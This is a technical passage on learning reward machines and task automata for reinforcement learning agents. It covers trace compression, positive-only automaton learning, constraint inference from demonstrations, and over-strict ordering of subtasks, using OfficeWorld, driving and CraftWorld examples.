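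| Route | True reward, discounted | Total with Φ(u_A) = 2 | Total with Φ(u_A) = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the office | 0 | 0.46 | −1 |
| Coffee, then office | 0.39 | 0.08 | −0.61 |

The agent skips the coffee when the accepting state has a potential of 2, even though the environment gives no reward for skipping it, and brings the coffee when the potential is 0. ISA's check for false acceptances would prevent this error.

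The rejecting state, u_R, has the opposite problem. Its distance to u_A is infinite, which Furelos-Blanco and colleagues replace in practice with a large number such as 10⁶, giving u_R a potential of about minus one million. Their OfficeWorld agent always moves in the direction it intends, so it can always avoid decorations. In the version that Xu and colleagues use, the agent slips to each of the two adjacent cells with a probability of 0.05. A single move with a 0.05 chance of slipping onto a decoration would reduce the expected return by about 50,000, while a delivery is worth less than 5 even with shaping. If every route to the office carried that risk, the agent would do better never to deliver the coffee. In the original task, breaking a decoration only loses the agent the reward of 1, so it should take the risk.

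Time limits need the same care. If the learning algorithm treats the cutoff as the end of the task, the agent gains by being in a high-potential state, such as holding the coffee, when time runs out. To prevent this, the designer can set the potential to zero at the cutoff or let the algorithm estimate the value of continuing from that point.

### Stages that disappear before learning starts

State merging can undo a bad merge when a trace contradicts it, but it can't recover a distinction that preprocessing has removed from the traces. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues compress their traces because an agent that has not yet found the goal moves at random and produces long traces full of irrelevant events, which slow the learner down. Many compression schemes assume that the duration of an event doesn't matter.

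Duration does matter in the driving task of Xu and colleagues, where each stop on an ordinary road must last exactly one time unit. On priority roads, the car must not stop at intersections. The car receives a reward of 1 if it reaches its destination, B, without breaking these rules, and 0 otherwise.

The true reward machine has two states for ordinary roads ("driving" and "stopped"), one for priority roads, and a sink for violations. The event sp means the car stops at an intersection, and pr means it ends up on a priority road. A car that stops correctly and then turns onto a priority road produces ⟨{sp}, {pr}⟩. The first label moves the machine to "stopped" and the second moves it to the priority road state. A car that waits for two time units produces ⟨{sp}, {sp}, {pr}⟩, and the second {sp} sends the machine to the sink.

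If the learner collapses repeated labels, both traces become ⟨{sp}, {pr}⟩. Suppose both cars then drive on to B in the same way. If the record contains only the legal drive, every automaton that fits it also rewards the long stop, provided the system compresses labels the same way when the agent acts. If the record contains both drives, the same trace appears once as a success and once as a failure, and no automaton of any size can fit both. ISA would keep adding states until it reached its time limit, which was two hours per automaton in the experiments.

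Deleting empty labels can erase violations too. Suppose a car on an ordinary road goes straight at two intersections. A car that follows the rules stops once at each and produces ⟨{sp}, {}, {sp}, {}⟩. A car that waits two time units at the first intersection and then drives through the second without stopping produces ⟨{sp}, {sp}, {}, {}⟩. Without the empty labels, both traces are ⟨{sp}, {sp}⟩, although the second car broke the rules twice.

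A designer who knows that duration matters can keep the repeated and empty labels, but this makes traces longer and learning slower. The designer can also define a separate event for the second time unit of a stop, which the compression would not remove. Neither option helps if the designer is relying on the learner to discover that the length of the stop matters.

Collapsing repeated labels can also prevent a reward cycle. In the coffee example, the machine from the third row of the table gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent spends in the office. If the system collapses repeated labels while the agent acts, the whole stay counts as a single b and the agent receives a total reward of 1.

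## Constraints that successful demonstrations never reveal

If every recorded episode is a success, the record doesn't show what the designer forbids. A one-state automaton that accepts everything fits any such record, as it does DeepSynth's traces. In the Coffee task, this automaton rewards an agent that breaks every decoration on its way to the office, and also one that does nothing.

If the learned automaton rewards everything the intended one does, and more, no number of successful demonstrations can reveal the error, because both automata reward every success. *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only* (Roy, Gaglione and colleagues, 2022) cites Gold's 1967 result that no algorithm can converge to the right finite automaton for every possible task from positive examples alone.

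Prob-IRM's prefix examples rule out the one-state automaton because they show that an incomplete delivery isn't a success. But a successful delivery never crosses a decoration, and neither do its prefixes, so they can't show that crossing one is a failure. Collecting real failures can be unacceptable. Roy and colleagues give the examples of medical devices and self-driving cars, where a negative example could mean an injured patient or pedestrian.

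### ISA before the first broken decoration

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues leave the rejecting state u_R out of ISA's search until a dead-end trace is recorded, which removes a third of the candidate facts and rules in the Coffee task. Each possible edge adds 17 candidates to the search: one fact that the edge exists and 16 rules that can block it, two for each of the eight events. With the states u₀, u₁, u_A and u_R and at most one edge from any state to another, there are six possible edges and 102 candidates. Leaving out u_R reduces these to four edges and 68 candidates.

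Until then, the automaton ignores broken decorations and still rewards the delivery. Keeping u_R in the search wouldn't solve the problem, because without a dead-end trace the record doesn't show which events should lead there. An edge to u_R on {mail} would fit the record as well as one on {decoration}.

In OfficeWorld, the agent produces the missing traces by accident. When the agent breaks a decoration, ISA adds the dead-end trace to the record and learns a new automaton that includes u_R. A decoration broken before the agent has coffee justifies an edge from u₀ only, so the agent has to break another one while carrying coffee before the record requires the edge from u₁. These accidents matter little in a simulator, but a person who demonstrates deliveries in a real office provides neither broken decorations nor a failure signal.

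### Accepting as little as possible

Without examples of failure, the learner needs another basis for rejecting sequences. Roy and colleagues use a criterion that Avellaneda and Petrenko proposed in 2018. The designer sets a maximum number of states, n. Among the automata with at most n states that accept all the examples, the learner returns one that is language-minimal, meaning that no other automaton in the group accepts a proper subset of its sequences.

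Suppose the only example is ⟨{coffee}, {office}⟩ and the possible labels are {coffee}, {office}, {mail} and {decoration}. The intended automaton accepts a delivery that passes the mail and rejects one that breaks a decoration. In this method, a run can leave an accepting state, and the automaton accepts a sequence only if its run ends in one. The table shows some language-minimal automata for different values of n.

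| n | Sequences the automaton accepts | Delivery that breaks a decoration | Delivery that passes the mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All | Accepts | Accepts |
| 2 | Those that end in an odd number of office labels in a row | Accepts | Accepts |
| 2 | Those with only coffee and office labels, in any order | Rejects | Rejects |
| 3 | Coffee then office, repeated any number of times, including zero | Rejects | Rejects |
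| 4 or more | The example only | Rejects | Rejects |

The setting n controls how far the automaton generalises. With one state it accepts every trace, while four states are enough for it to accept only the example: one for the start, one for carrying coffee, one for success and one for everything else.

All of these automata treat the mail and the decorations the same way. Neither label appears in the example, so swapping the two labels in any language-minimal automaton gives another language-minimal automaton. The criterion therefore gives no reason to prefer the one that protects the decorations.

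A demonstration in which the agent passes the mail breaks this symmetry. If the record also contains ⟨{coffee}, {mail}, {office}⟩ and n is 4, one language-minimal automaton accepts coffee, then any number of mail labels, then office. It rejects traces with a broken decoration, but it also rejects ⟨{mail}, {coffee}, {office}⟩, so it is too strict about when the agent may pass the mail.

Roy and colleagues find a language-minimal automaton with a SAT solver:

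1. Start with the one-state automaton that accepts everything.
2. Ask the solver for an automaton with at most n states that accepts all the examples and a strictly smaller set of sequences than the current one.
3. If the solver finds one, make it the current automaton and repeat step 2. Otherwise, return the current automaton.

The formula in step 2 follows the old and new automata in parallel. It requires the new automaton to reject every sequence that the old one rejects, and at least one sequence of length n² or less that the old one accepts. The search must end because only finitely many automata have at most n states. When several language-minimal automata exist, as with n = 2 in the table, the one the search reaches depends on which solutions the solver finds along the way.

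Avellaneda and Petrenko's original algorithm instead generates artificial negative examples to eliminate candidate automata, and many of the candidates it tries are no better than the current one. Roy and colleagues compared the two methods on 28 random automata with 2 to 10 states, using 1,000 accepted sequences from each. Their method needed 0.14 times as many iterations on average, but the running times were similar, with an average ratio of 1.09. The comparison measures how efficiently each method finds a language-minimal automaton, so it doesn't show how often such an automaton matches the intended one.

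In another experiment, they took 12 common patterns in linear temporal logic, a language for rules that use terms such as "always" and "eventually", and generated 10,000 positive sequences from each. In five cases, the formula learned by their main method was at least as strict as the true one. In the other seven, it accepted some sequence that the true formula forbids, despite the large number of examples. This version of the method limits the length of the sequences it compares, so it doesn't guarantee a minimal result.

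### Choosing the automaton that accepts the fewest sequences

Bordais and Neider (2025), in *Learning DFAs from Positive Examples Only via Word Counting*, look for the automaton with at most n states that accepts the fewest sequences of up to 2n − 2 labels. Any two automata of this size that accept different sets must differ on at least one sequence within that length. An automaton that accepts a strictly smaller set than another therefore has a lower count, so the automaton with the lowest count is always language-minimal.

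Counting the sequences an automaton accepts allows binary search. With nine labels and n = 4, there are 597,871 sequences of up to six labels. Each call to a SAT solver checks whether some suitable automaton accepts at most k of them and halves the range of k, so the search takes at most 20 calls. The best known bound on the earlier algorithm's solver calls grows exponentially with n. Bordais and Neider also prove that the counting question is NP-complete.

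In practice, their integer programming implementation was much slower than Roy and colleagues' algorithm. The older algorithm took at most about 20 steps on the same 28 samples, so its exponential bound hardly mattered. The count was more useful for finding a good starting automaton. A quick search for a low count, followed by the older algorithm, was significantly faster overall in three of the ten hardest cases.

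Counting accepted sequences can also decide between language-minimal automata, but the automaton with the lowest count isn't necessarily the safest. For the two automata with n = 2 in the table, the count covers sequences of at most two labels. The automaton that accepts sequences ending at the office accepts four: {office} alone, and {office} after coffee, mail or a decoration. The one that allows only coffee and office labels accepts seven, including the empty sequence. With four possible labels, choosing the lowest count therefore selects the first automaton, which rewards a delivery even if the agent breaks decorations on the way.

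If the designer adds A, B, C and D to the list of labels, the first count rises to eight and the second stays at seven. Counting now selects the automaton that rejects broken decorations, even though the demonstrations are the same and the four new labels are irrelevant to the task.

### What a detour reveals

Language minimality does not account for what the demonstrator could have done instead. A person who wants to reach the office usually takes a short route, so an unexplained detour is evidence that something on the shorter route is forbidden.

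Suppose a demonstrator takes 12 steps around some decorations, although the direct route across them takes 8. To keep the example simple, assume that these are the only routes and that the probability of each permitted route is proportional to e raised to minus its length. If breaking decorations is allowed, the long route has a probability of

e⁻¹² / (e⁻⁸ + e⁻¹²) = 1 / (1 + e⁴) ≈ 0.018.

If breaking decorations is forbidden, only the long route remains, so its probability is 1. The long route is therefore about 56 times as likely with the ban as without it. A designer who initially gave the ban a 1% chance should raise this to 36% after seeing the long route taken once and to 97% after seeing it taken twice.

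The evidence for the ban is weaker when several routes avoid the decorations. If five 12-step routes do, the ban raises the probability of the demonstrated route from 0.017 to 0.2, a factor of only 12.

*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) turns this reasoning into an algorithm. The algorithm needs a model of the environment, the demonstrator's ordinary reward (such as minus the distance travelled), and a list of possible bans on cells, actions or features. It calculates how often a demonstrator who knew of no bans would violate each one. Among the bans that no demonstration violates, it adds the one that this demonstrator would violate most often. It then recalculates with this ban in place and repeats the process until another ban would barely improve the fit between predicted and observed routes.

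This approach treats the absence of a decoration from the traces as stronger evidence of a ban when crossing it would have shortened the route. If demonstrators avoid a decoration that lies on a path four steps shorter, that is strong evidence. If they never cross one in a far corner of the building, that is hardly evidence, because they would not have gone there anyway. When the ban applies to the feature "decoration" instead of a particular cell, a single detour can be enough to infer that every decoration in the building is off limits.

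Scobee and Sastry tested the algorithm on a 9-by-9 grid with 100 simulated demonstrations from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right. It correctly found bans on a feature, an action and individual cells. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because a demonstrator heading to the bottom-right corner would almost never make that move anyway. An agent with a goal up and to the left would have a reason to break this rule.

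The same idea has a version without probabilities. In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018), Chou, Berenson and Ozay look for routes that satisfy all the known constraints and score better than the demonstrated one on the demonstrator's objective. They assume that the demonstrator comes within a known margin of the best possible score, so an alternative that is better by more than this margin must violate an unknown constraint. If demonstrators never take more than 25% longer than necessary, a 12-step delivery shows that the 8-step route is forbidden. If they may take up to 50% longer, the delivery doesn't show this, because 12 is exactly 50% more than 8.

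Even when a demonstrator reliably takes a detour, the reason may be unclear. If the direct route crosses both a decoration and the mail, a ban on either would explain the detour. *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (2020) treats a state as certainly unsafe only if every constraint consistent with the demonstrations forbids it. By this standard, neither the mail nor the decoration would be certainly unsafe. A second demonstration that crosses the mail would show that the ban is on the decoration.

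### Rules that depend on what happened earlier

Scobee and Sastry's bans apply at every step, but a task automaton can also express history-dependent rules such as "don't enter the office before picking up coffee". In *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017) search a large pool of such rules for the one most probable given the demonstrations, taking account of randomness in the environment. In *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019) reduce the running time from exponential to polynomial in episode length. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* applies the idea directly to automata by combining a planner that models an imperfect demonstrator with an algorithm that learns automata from labelled examples.

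*ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) generates the missing negative examples with reinforcement learning, alternating between two steps. First, a genetic algorithm searches for a temporal-logic rule that accepts every demonstration and rejects as many of the agent's past trajectories as possible. Then the agent learns to collect as much reward as it can under that rule. If the agent exploits a gap in the rule, the resulting trajectories help the next search close it.

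The experiments covered two navigation tasks, with 20 demonstrations each, and two simulated manipulation tasks, wiping a surface and inserting a peg, with 100 each. To separate errors in the learned rules from errors in the agent's behaviour, one learned rule per task was checked on 1,000 trajectories that satisfied it. The table shows how many of these violated the true rule.

| Task | True rule | Violations |
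|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Always avoid red, and avoid blue until reaching green | 1.3% |
| Navigation | Visit red, green and blue in that order | 18.5% |
| Wiping | Press hard enough between two points, and avoid contact elsewhere | 0% |
| Peg insertion | Keep the required contacts while tilting and inserting the peg | 11.2% |

These figures measure over-generalisation directly, but only for the trajectories the trained agents produced. The ordering task, which resembles VisitABCD, had the highest rate.

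When agents trained under the learned rules in new environments, their violation rate on the peg task was 63.3%. Most of these violations were small, and a single brief one was enough for an episode to count as a violation. Cho and colleagues attribute part of the high rate to their training method, which lets the agent accept a penalty for breaking the rule in exchange for more reward. Most of the other methods they tested had violation rates above 85.9% in the new environments.

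Their results also suggest checking whether an agent earns more task reward than the expert, since it may then have found a shortcut that the expert knew to be forbidden. Cho and colleagues interpret such scores as a failure either to learn the constraint or to enforce it. The check requires a known task reward, which is not available when the automaton itself has to supply the reward.

### Careless demonstrators and other motives

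The calculation with 8 and 12 steps assumes that the demonstrator strongly prefers short routes. Scobee and Sastry's full model includes a parameter β for this preference, with a route's probability proportional to e^(−β × length). The original example has β = 1.

| β | Probability of the detour without a ban | How many times as likely it is with a ban |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.018 | 56 |
| 0.5 | 0.119 | 8.4 |
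| 0.1 | 0.401 | 2.5 |

If the demonstrator is careless but the learner assumes β = 1, the learner will overestimate the evidence for a ban. It may then forbid a good route because the demonstrator carelessly took another.

A careless mistake can also hide a real ban. Suppose 99 demonstrators walk around the decorations and one steps on a decoration by accident. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm discards any ban that a demonstration violates, so it would discard the ban on stepping on decorations despite the other 99 demonstrations. Cho and colleagues' search also gives a rule a score of zero if a single demonstration violates it.

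A model that allowed occasional violations would keep the ban. If people follow the rule 99% of the time, these 100 routes have a probability of 0.99⁹⁹ × 0.01, or about 0.004, compared with about 10⁻¹⁷³ without any rule. Scobee and Sastry leave this kind of extension to future work. Without it, someone has to remove the failed demonstrations before learning starts.

Demonstrators may also have reasons that the model omits. A person might take a longer route in order to collect the mail, greet a colleague or avoid a crowded corridor. If the assumed reward includes only distance, the algorithm can explain the detour only by inferring that the shorter route is banned. Repeated demonstrations by people with the same habit make this false ban look more certain.

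In an experiment with 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle, Scobee and Sastry reduced this problem by first learning an ordinary reward from people who walked through the same space without the obstacle, so that the model would already include some of their habits. The algorithm detected the obstacle, but it also inferred three constraints that didn't exist. In the simulated grid, false constraints were frequent with fewer than ten demonstrations and a low threshold for adding new constraints, and became less common with more demonstrations.

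Caution is another reason to avoid a cell. If the floor is slippery, a sensible person keeps some distance from the decorations, and a model that doesn't account for slipping may infer that the cells beside them are forbidden too. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) extends the method to environments where actions have random outcomes, and estimates the demonstrator's risk tolerance together with the constraints.

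Restricting the possible bans also matters, because an algorithm that can forbid any combination of states and actions fits the demonstrations best by forbidding everything that nobody did. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding simple bans one at a time and stopping early. Their stopping threshold plays a similar role to n in the language-minimal method, and also has to come from outside the demonstrations.

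### Writing the known bans by hand

A designer who already knows some of the constraints can give them to the learner directly. *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues, 2026) combines successful demonstrations with a hand-written safety rule in temporal logic. The rule replaces a potentially infinite set of negative examples. The learner uses state merging to build an automaton with a probability on each transition, and assumes that the demonstrator prefers common behaviour.

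In one of the paper's examples, an underwater robot must leave a coral reef within one step of entering it. If a demonstration contains a single coral label and the learner merges the states before and after it, the resulting loop allows the robot to stay in the coral indefinitely, even though no demonstrator did so.

Watanabe and colleagues describe two ways to keep a learned automaton from accepting unsafe sequences. The first learns the automaton without the safety rule and then removes all the unsafe sequences. This deletes transitions, which changes the probabilities of those that remain. For example, if a state's transitions for coral, fish and a shipwreck have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, deleting the coral transition raises the other two to 0.6 and 0.4. Over many states, such changes can distort how the automaton represents the demonstrator's preferences.

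The second method applies the rule during learning. It marks each state of the initial tree with the corresponding state of a small automaton for the safety rule, and merges two states only if their marks match. In the coral example, the state before the coral and the state after it have different marks, so they stay separate. Watanabe and colleagues prove that the final automaton accepts no sequence that breaks the rule if no demonstration does.

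The guarantee covers only the rules the designer wrote down. If the designer forgets a history-dependent rule, the learner can still merge states in a way that permits violations. Simple bans such as "never break a decoration" need no formula here, because the learner never creates a transition for a label absent from the demonstrations. For the same reason, it creates no transition for the mail if no demonstration passed it.

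### Hazards without a label

All these methods can fail if the labels don't distinguish safe behaviour from unsafe behaviour. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues, 2022) uses a small workspace in which a robot must bring coffee to the office without meeting an obstacle.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
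| Row 1 | Start | Coffee | | | |
| Row 2 | | Obstacle | Obstacle | Office | |

Suppose the designer's list of events includes coffee and office but leaves out obstacles. A robot that picks up the coffee, continues along the top row and then steps down into the office produces the trace ⟨{}, {coffee}, {}, {}, {office}⟩. If it instead steps down from the coffee and crosses both obstacles, it produces the same trace, so no automaton can reward only the safe delivery, just as none could distinguish the compressed driving traces. If the record contains only safe deliveries, nothing in it reveals the problem, and the learner returns an automaton that also rewards the unsafe ones.

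The demonstrators' choice of route still gives some evidence of the constraint. Three shortest routes lead from the coffee to the office, and two of them cross an obstacle. If we ignore longer routes and ten demonstrators all take the safe one, their choices are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 times as likely with a ban on the two obstacle cells as without it. An algorithm that can ban individual cells could learn to avoid them. But the task automaton can't represent this ban, because it never receives the robot's position, and a ban on two particular cells is useless in another building.

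Verginis and colleagues study a related problem, in which the list includes obstacles but the sensors make mistakes. In their example, the robot wrongly estimates that there is an obstacle in the coffee cell and an office in the cell above the real one. The correct reward machine would treat a safe delivery as a failure as soon as the robot picked up the coffee. No other machine can reproduce the true rewards either. If the robot can wait in place, waiting in the false office produces the same estimated labels as moving from there into the real one, but only the move earns the reward.

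Their algorithm keeps a probability for each event in each cell, updates it with new measurements and relearns the machine when necessary. They prove that it eventually finds a machine equivalent to the true one if the episodes are long enough and the estimated labels eventually become more likely right than wrong. The algorithm corrects errors about events on the list, but it doesn't add events that are missing from it.

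Experiments on constraint learning usually start with a suitable list of features or events. Cho and colleagues gave every method they compared the features related to the true constraints, and *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* uses a small set of predefined events. These results therefore don't show how well the methods would work if the designer had overlooked a hazard when choosing what to measure.

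## Valid alternatives that earn no reward

Demonstrators' habits can mislead a learner about the order of steps, just as they can about forbidden places. If everyone who demonstrates a task happens to do two steps in the same order, the learned automaton may under-generalise by requiring that order and giving no reward for the other.

### Coffee and mail in either order

In the CoffeeMail task, the agent may collect the coffee and the mail in either order before it goes to the office. Suppose every demonstrator fetches the coffee first. The record contains the goal trace ⟨{coffee}, {mail}, {office}⟩, its prefixes, and the incomplete traces ⟨{office}⟩, ⟨{coffee}, {office}⟩ and ⟨{mail}, {office}⟩, which show that the agent needs both items. The only chain that fits this record is coffee, then mail, then office. On the trace ⟨{mail}, {coffee}, {office}⟩, the chain does not advance at the mail,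 but it does at the coffee. It still requires mail when the agent reaches the office, so the agent earns no reward.

If the record also contains ⟨{mail}, {coffee}, {office}⟩ as a goal trace, no chain fits, and the learner needs an automaton that branches. The intended automaton has four stages before u_A: nothing collected, coffee only, mail only, and both. The chain has three, and the difference grows quickly with the number of items. *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks* (Levina, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) points out that a reward machine for N subtasks in any order needs a state for every subset of completed subtasks, or 2^N states. With ten items to take to the office, the intended automaton needs 1,024 stages, while a chain that fixes one of the 3,628,800 possible orders needs only 11. A learner that prefers fewer states therefore favours a fixed order as long as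 the record allows one.

A second goal trace doesn't guarantee that the learner will find the intended automaton either. An automaton that accepts after any three labels also has three stages, and it fits both goal traces and all the incomplete ones. If the learner chose that automaton, it would stop rejecting a correct order but start rewarding ⟨{A}, {B}, {office}⟩.

### Orders inferred from a few demonstrations

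Shehab and colleagues note that methods for learning reward machines from demonstrations often handle only single-stage tasks, which have no order of stages to get wrong. Researchers working on robots that learn from people have studied the problem more directly.

In *TaPeR*, Röfer, Stepanova and Valada (2026) learn a precedence graph, where an arrow from one step to another means the first must come earlier. They compare their method with a 2007 rule from Pardowitz and colleagues, which keeps every observed order as a requirement until a demonstration contradicts it. This rule makes a mistake when all the demonstrators happen to choose the same optional order. If each of them tosses a coin to choose between coffee first and mail first, three demonstrations all agree 25% of the time and seven agree 1.6% of the time. If 90% of people fetch the coffee first, these figures rise to 73% and 48%.

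TaPeR softens the rule. When all n demonstrations show the same order, it starts with a probability of 1 − (½)ⁿ⁺¹ that the order is required, which is 0.94 for three demonstrations. It then adjusts this probability according to whether the steps involve the same object. Picking up a cup and putting it down involve the same object, so this pair keeps its high probability. Picking up a cup and picking up a letter usually share no object, so TaPeR multiplies their probability by 0.05. The result is below the 0.2 threshold for keeping an arrow, so the robot may pick up the letter first even though nobody has demonstrated that order.

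Röfer and colleagues tested both approaches on 16 short tasks and on eight new ones with up to 14 steps, using two to seven demonstrations. They scored the arrows with F1, which combines the share of learned arrows that are correct with the share of correct arrows that were found. On the new tasks, TaPeR did better than the older rule with two or three demonstrations but worse with more. However, when the sampling favoured demonstrations with similar orders, TaPeR scored 0.92 and the older rule 0.82. More demonstrations help the older rule only if they include the alternative orders.

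Some probabilistic learners favour strict requirements. In *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2021), the learner infers temporal-logic rules, and each extra rule in a candidate specification doubles the likelihood of every demonstration that satisfies the whole specification. Seven coffee-first demonstrations therefore favour a coffee-first rule over no rule by a factor of 128, before the learner applies its prior. This is sensible if demonstrators would otherwise choose either order equally often, but if they share a habit, the learner treats it as a requirement.

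Shah and colleagues saw this happen when they inferred a specification from 71 demonstrations of six people setting a dinner table. The true specification required the large plate before the small plate and the small plate before the bowl. With one of the two priors they tested, the most probable specification also required the fork before the spoon, even though four demonstrations broke that rule. Their method allows some violations because demonstrators make mistakes, and it can't distinguish a mistake from an unusual but valid choice.

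Another approach separates conflicting demonstrations. *Unified Learning of Temporal Task Structure and Action Timing for Bimanual Robot Manipulation* (2026) handles demonstrations with contradictory timings, which sometimes arise because people did the task in different ways. Its algorithm chooses a pair of actions, tries each feasible time relation between them, such as "before" or "overlaps", and continues until it has complete sets of relations without contradictions. For CoffeeMail, getting the coffee first and getting the mail first could then both be valid, but only if someone has demonstrated both.

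### Machines built from plans

The most direct evidence on the drawbacks of strictness comes from reward machines that a planner builds. Varricchione and colleagues start from a planning model that lists the conditions each high-level action needs and the facts it changes, instead of learning from traces.

Earlier methods built a machine from a single plan. A sequential plan for CraftWorld's iron bridge, such as "get wood, get iron, use the factory", fixes every step. A partial-order plan for the same bridge lets the agent get wood and iron in either order but still rules out the rope bridge. Varricchione and colleagues build what they call a maximally permissive reward machine from all the partial-order plans for the goal:

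1. Find every partial-order plan. The search starts from the goal, adds actions that supply each missing condition, and tries every consistent way to stop one action from undoing a condition that another needs.
2. List every complete order of actions that these plans allow.
3. Create a machine state for each sequence of planning states that an unfinished plan can pass through, and one more for the goal.
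4. When the agent completes an action, update the current planning state with the action's effects. Move to the matching machine state if some plan continues this way, or to the goal state if the goal now holds. Otherwise stay put.
5. Give a reward of 0 for reaching the goal and −1 for every other transition.

For the bridge task, two partial-order plans allow four complete orders, and the machine has nine states. For CoffeeMail, one partial-order plan allows both orders, and the construction gives six states. The smallest automaton needs only five if decorations are ignored. The construction has an extra state because it keeps "coffee, then mail" and "mail, then coffee" separate after the agent has both items.

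Let V_all(s), V_partial(s) and V_seq(s) be the values, from environment state s, of the best policies under the three kinds of machine. Varricchione and colleagues prove that

V_all(s) ≥ V_partial(s) ≥ V_seq(s) for every s.

The inequalities hold because any policy that follows a sequential plan remains available under a partial-order plan that includes that sequence, and any policy for one partial-order plan remains available when the machine includes all the partial-order plans. The second inequality therefore compares a partial-order plan only with one of its own sequences, so a partial-order plan for the iron bridge can be worse than a sequential plan for the rope bridge if grass is close and iron is far away.

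The permissive machine loses nothing compared with the fastest way to reach the goal if the planning model is adequate. A model is adequate if it can express the goal and if a policy that reaches the goal in the fewest steps passes through the labels of some plan in an order that the plan allows. If the fastest policy uses grass to build a rope bridge and the model leaves out grass, the model is not adequate.

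The argument also applies to learned automata, because an agent's best policy depends on which sequences earn rewards, whether a planner or a learner produced the machine. Suppose two learned automata reward the sets H₁ and H₂, with H₁ ⊆ H₂ ⊆ I, where I is again the set that the intended automaton rewards. The second automaton rewards every route that the first does, so its shortest rewarded route is never longer. An automaton learned from coffee-first demonstrations is in the same position as a machine built from one sequential plan. The remedy is harder to transfer, because a planner can work out an untried order from what each action requires, and traces don't contain that information.

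### What the permissive machine gained in CraftWorld

Varricchione and colleagues tested the machines on three tasks. In the first, the agent builds a bridge. In the second, it uses a bridge to collect gold. In the third, it can collect either gold or a gem, and the gem requires an axe made from a stick and iron. The first two tasks each have two partial-order plans and four sequential plans, and the third has three partial-order plans and seven sequential plans.

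Each task had 10 maps of 41 by 41 cells. A separate agent trained on each map with each machine for 10 million steps, in episodes of at most 1,000 steps, with a reward of −1 per step and no discount. Each agent was evaluated from five fixed starting positions after every 10,000 training steps. In all three tasks, agents with the permissive machine earned the highest rewards, followed by agents with partial-order plans, then agents with sequential plans.

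One map for the gold-or-gem task shows how much can depend on the plan:

| Machine | Result |
|---|---|
| All plans | Collected the gem in 60 steps |
| Gem plan only | Collected the gem in 60 steps |
| Rope-bridge plan only | Collected gold in 63 steps |
| Iron-bridge plan only | Had not completed the task after 10 million training steps |

Allowing only one plan did no harm here when it was the right plan for the starting position, and added only three steps when it was nearly as good. The iron-bridge result is much worse, but it doesn't show whether the agent failed because the task was impossible under that plan or too hard to learn.

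The researchers chose maps and starting positions where different plans are quicker from different places. On the first bridge map, for instance, the iron bridge is quicker from the top half and the rope bridge from the bottom half. The experiment shows that permissiveness helps when the best plan varies, but not how often that happens elsewhere. The comparison also pools agents that have a good single plan with agents that have a bad one, so a designer who knew the best plan could expect a smaller gain from permissiveness.

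The permissive agents learned more slowly in every task, most noticeably in the gold-or-gem task. They had more machine states to learn about and more routes to compare. Building the machine can also take a lot of computation, because the number of partial-order plans can grow exponentially with the number of actions. Varricchione and colleagues suggest using a varied sample of plans instead, which would give up some quality for a smaller machine.

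Levina and colleagues reduce the amount of learning needed without fixing the order of subtasks. Their agent learns one policy for each subtask, such as reaching a particular box, and a separate high-level policy chooses which subtask to do next. The agent can then reuse what it has learned about reaching a box, regardless of what it has already collected. In experiments across four domains, this approach scaled better than the baseline algorithms on long tasks with unordered parts.

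### What the missing order costs the agent

Suppose the agent starts at one end of a corridor. The mail is 2 steps away, the coffee machine 8 and the office 12, and the discount factor is 0.99. The learned automaton requires coffee before mail, but the agent must cross the mail cell to reach the coffee machine. The effect of this mistake depends on what happens when the agent first crosses the mail cell.

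| Mail before coffee | Best behaviour under the automaton | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Counts, as intended | Go straight through in 12 steps | 0.895 |
| Doesn't count, but the agent can collect mail again later | Go back for the mail, 24 steps in all | 0.794 |
| Doesn't count, and the mail is then gone | Nothing earns a reward | 0, unless the agent delivers both items by chance |
| Leads to the rejecting state, with a reward of −1 | Never reach the mail | 0 |

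In the second row, the agent still does the job, but strictness makes it walk past the mail, fetch the coffee and then turn back, which takes twice as long.

In the third row, the task becomes impossible from this starting point. OfficeWorld lets an agent visit the mail repeatedly, but many real items are gone once collected. In Levina and colleagues' delivery environment, entering a box's cell collects the box and clears the cell, so the event can't occur again. An agent that starts between the mail and the coffee machine can still fetch the coffee first and earn the reward, so a test from there wouldn't reveal the problem. A time limit can have the same effect as removing the mail. If episodes end after 20 steps, an agent that takes the 24-step route never earns a reward, even if the mail stays where it is.

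In the fourth row, unlike the others, the agent learns from the automaton to avoid a good option. A reward of 0 for mail first gives the agent no reason to prefer that order, but a reward of −1 gives it a reason to avoid the mail, which in this corridor means abandoning the task. If there were a way around the mail cell, the agent would take it to reach the coffee machine first. An agent that avoids the mail also rarely produces the trace that would correct the automaton.

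The completion convention often determines which of these harms occurs. If the automaton stays in the same state after an unexpected event, the agent has to do the extra walking or, if the item is gone, faces an impossible task. If the automaton rejects unexpected events, the agent learns to avoid them, so a person's habit has the same effect as a ban.

### When a fixed order is harmless or wanted

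Shah and colleagues classify unnecessary ordering rules as "extra" rather than incorrect, because a robot that obeys them still sets the table properly. That is reasonable if every item is always available and nobody minds a longer route. An extra rule can also be harmless in a reward. If the agent in the corridor starts between the coffee machine and the office, it passes the coffee machine on its way to the mail anyway, so the coffee-first automaton and the intended one lead to the same route. The coffee-first automaton also has fewer states to learn.

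Sometimes the observed order follows an unwritten safety rule. Suppose the mail includes confidential letters, and staff fetch coffee first so that they never carry letters into a shared kitchen. The traces would look the same if fetching coffee first were only a habit. But the intended automaton requires coffee first, so an automaton that allows either order is over-generalised. In the corridor, the agent would carry the letters past the coffee machine every time, because that route is 12 steps shorter.

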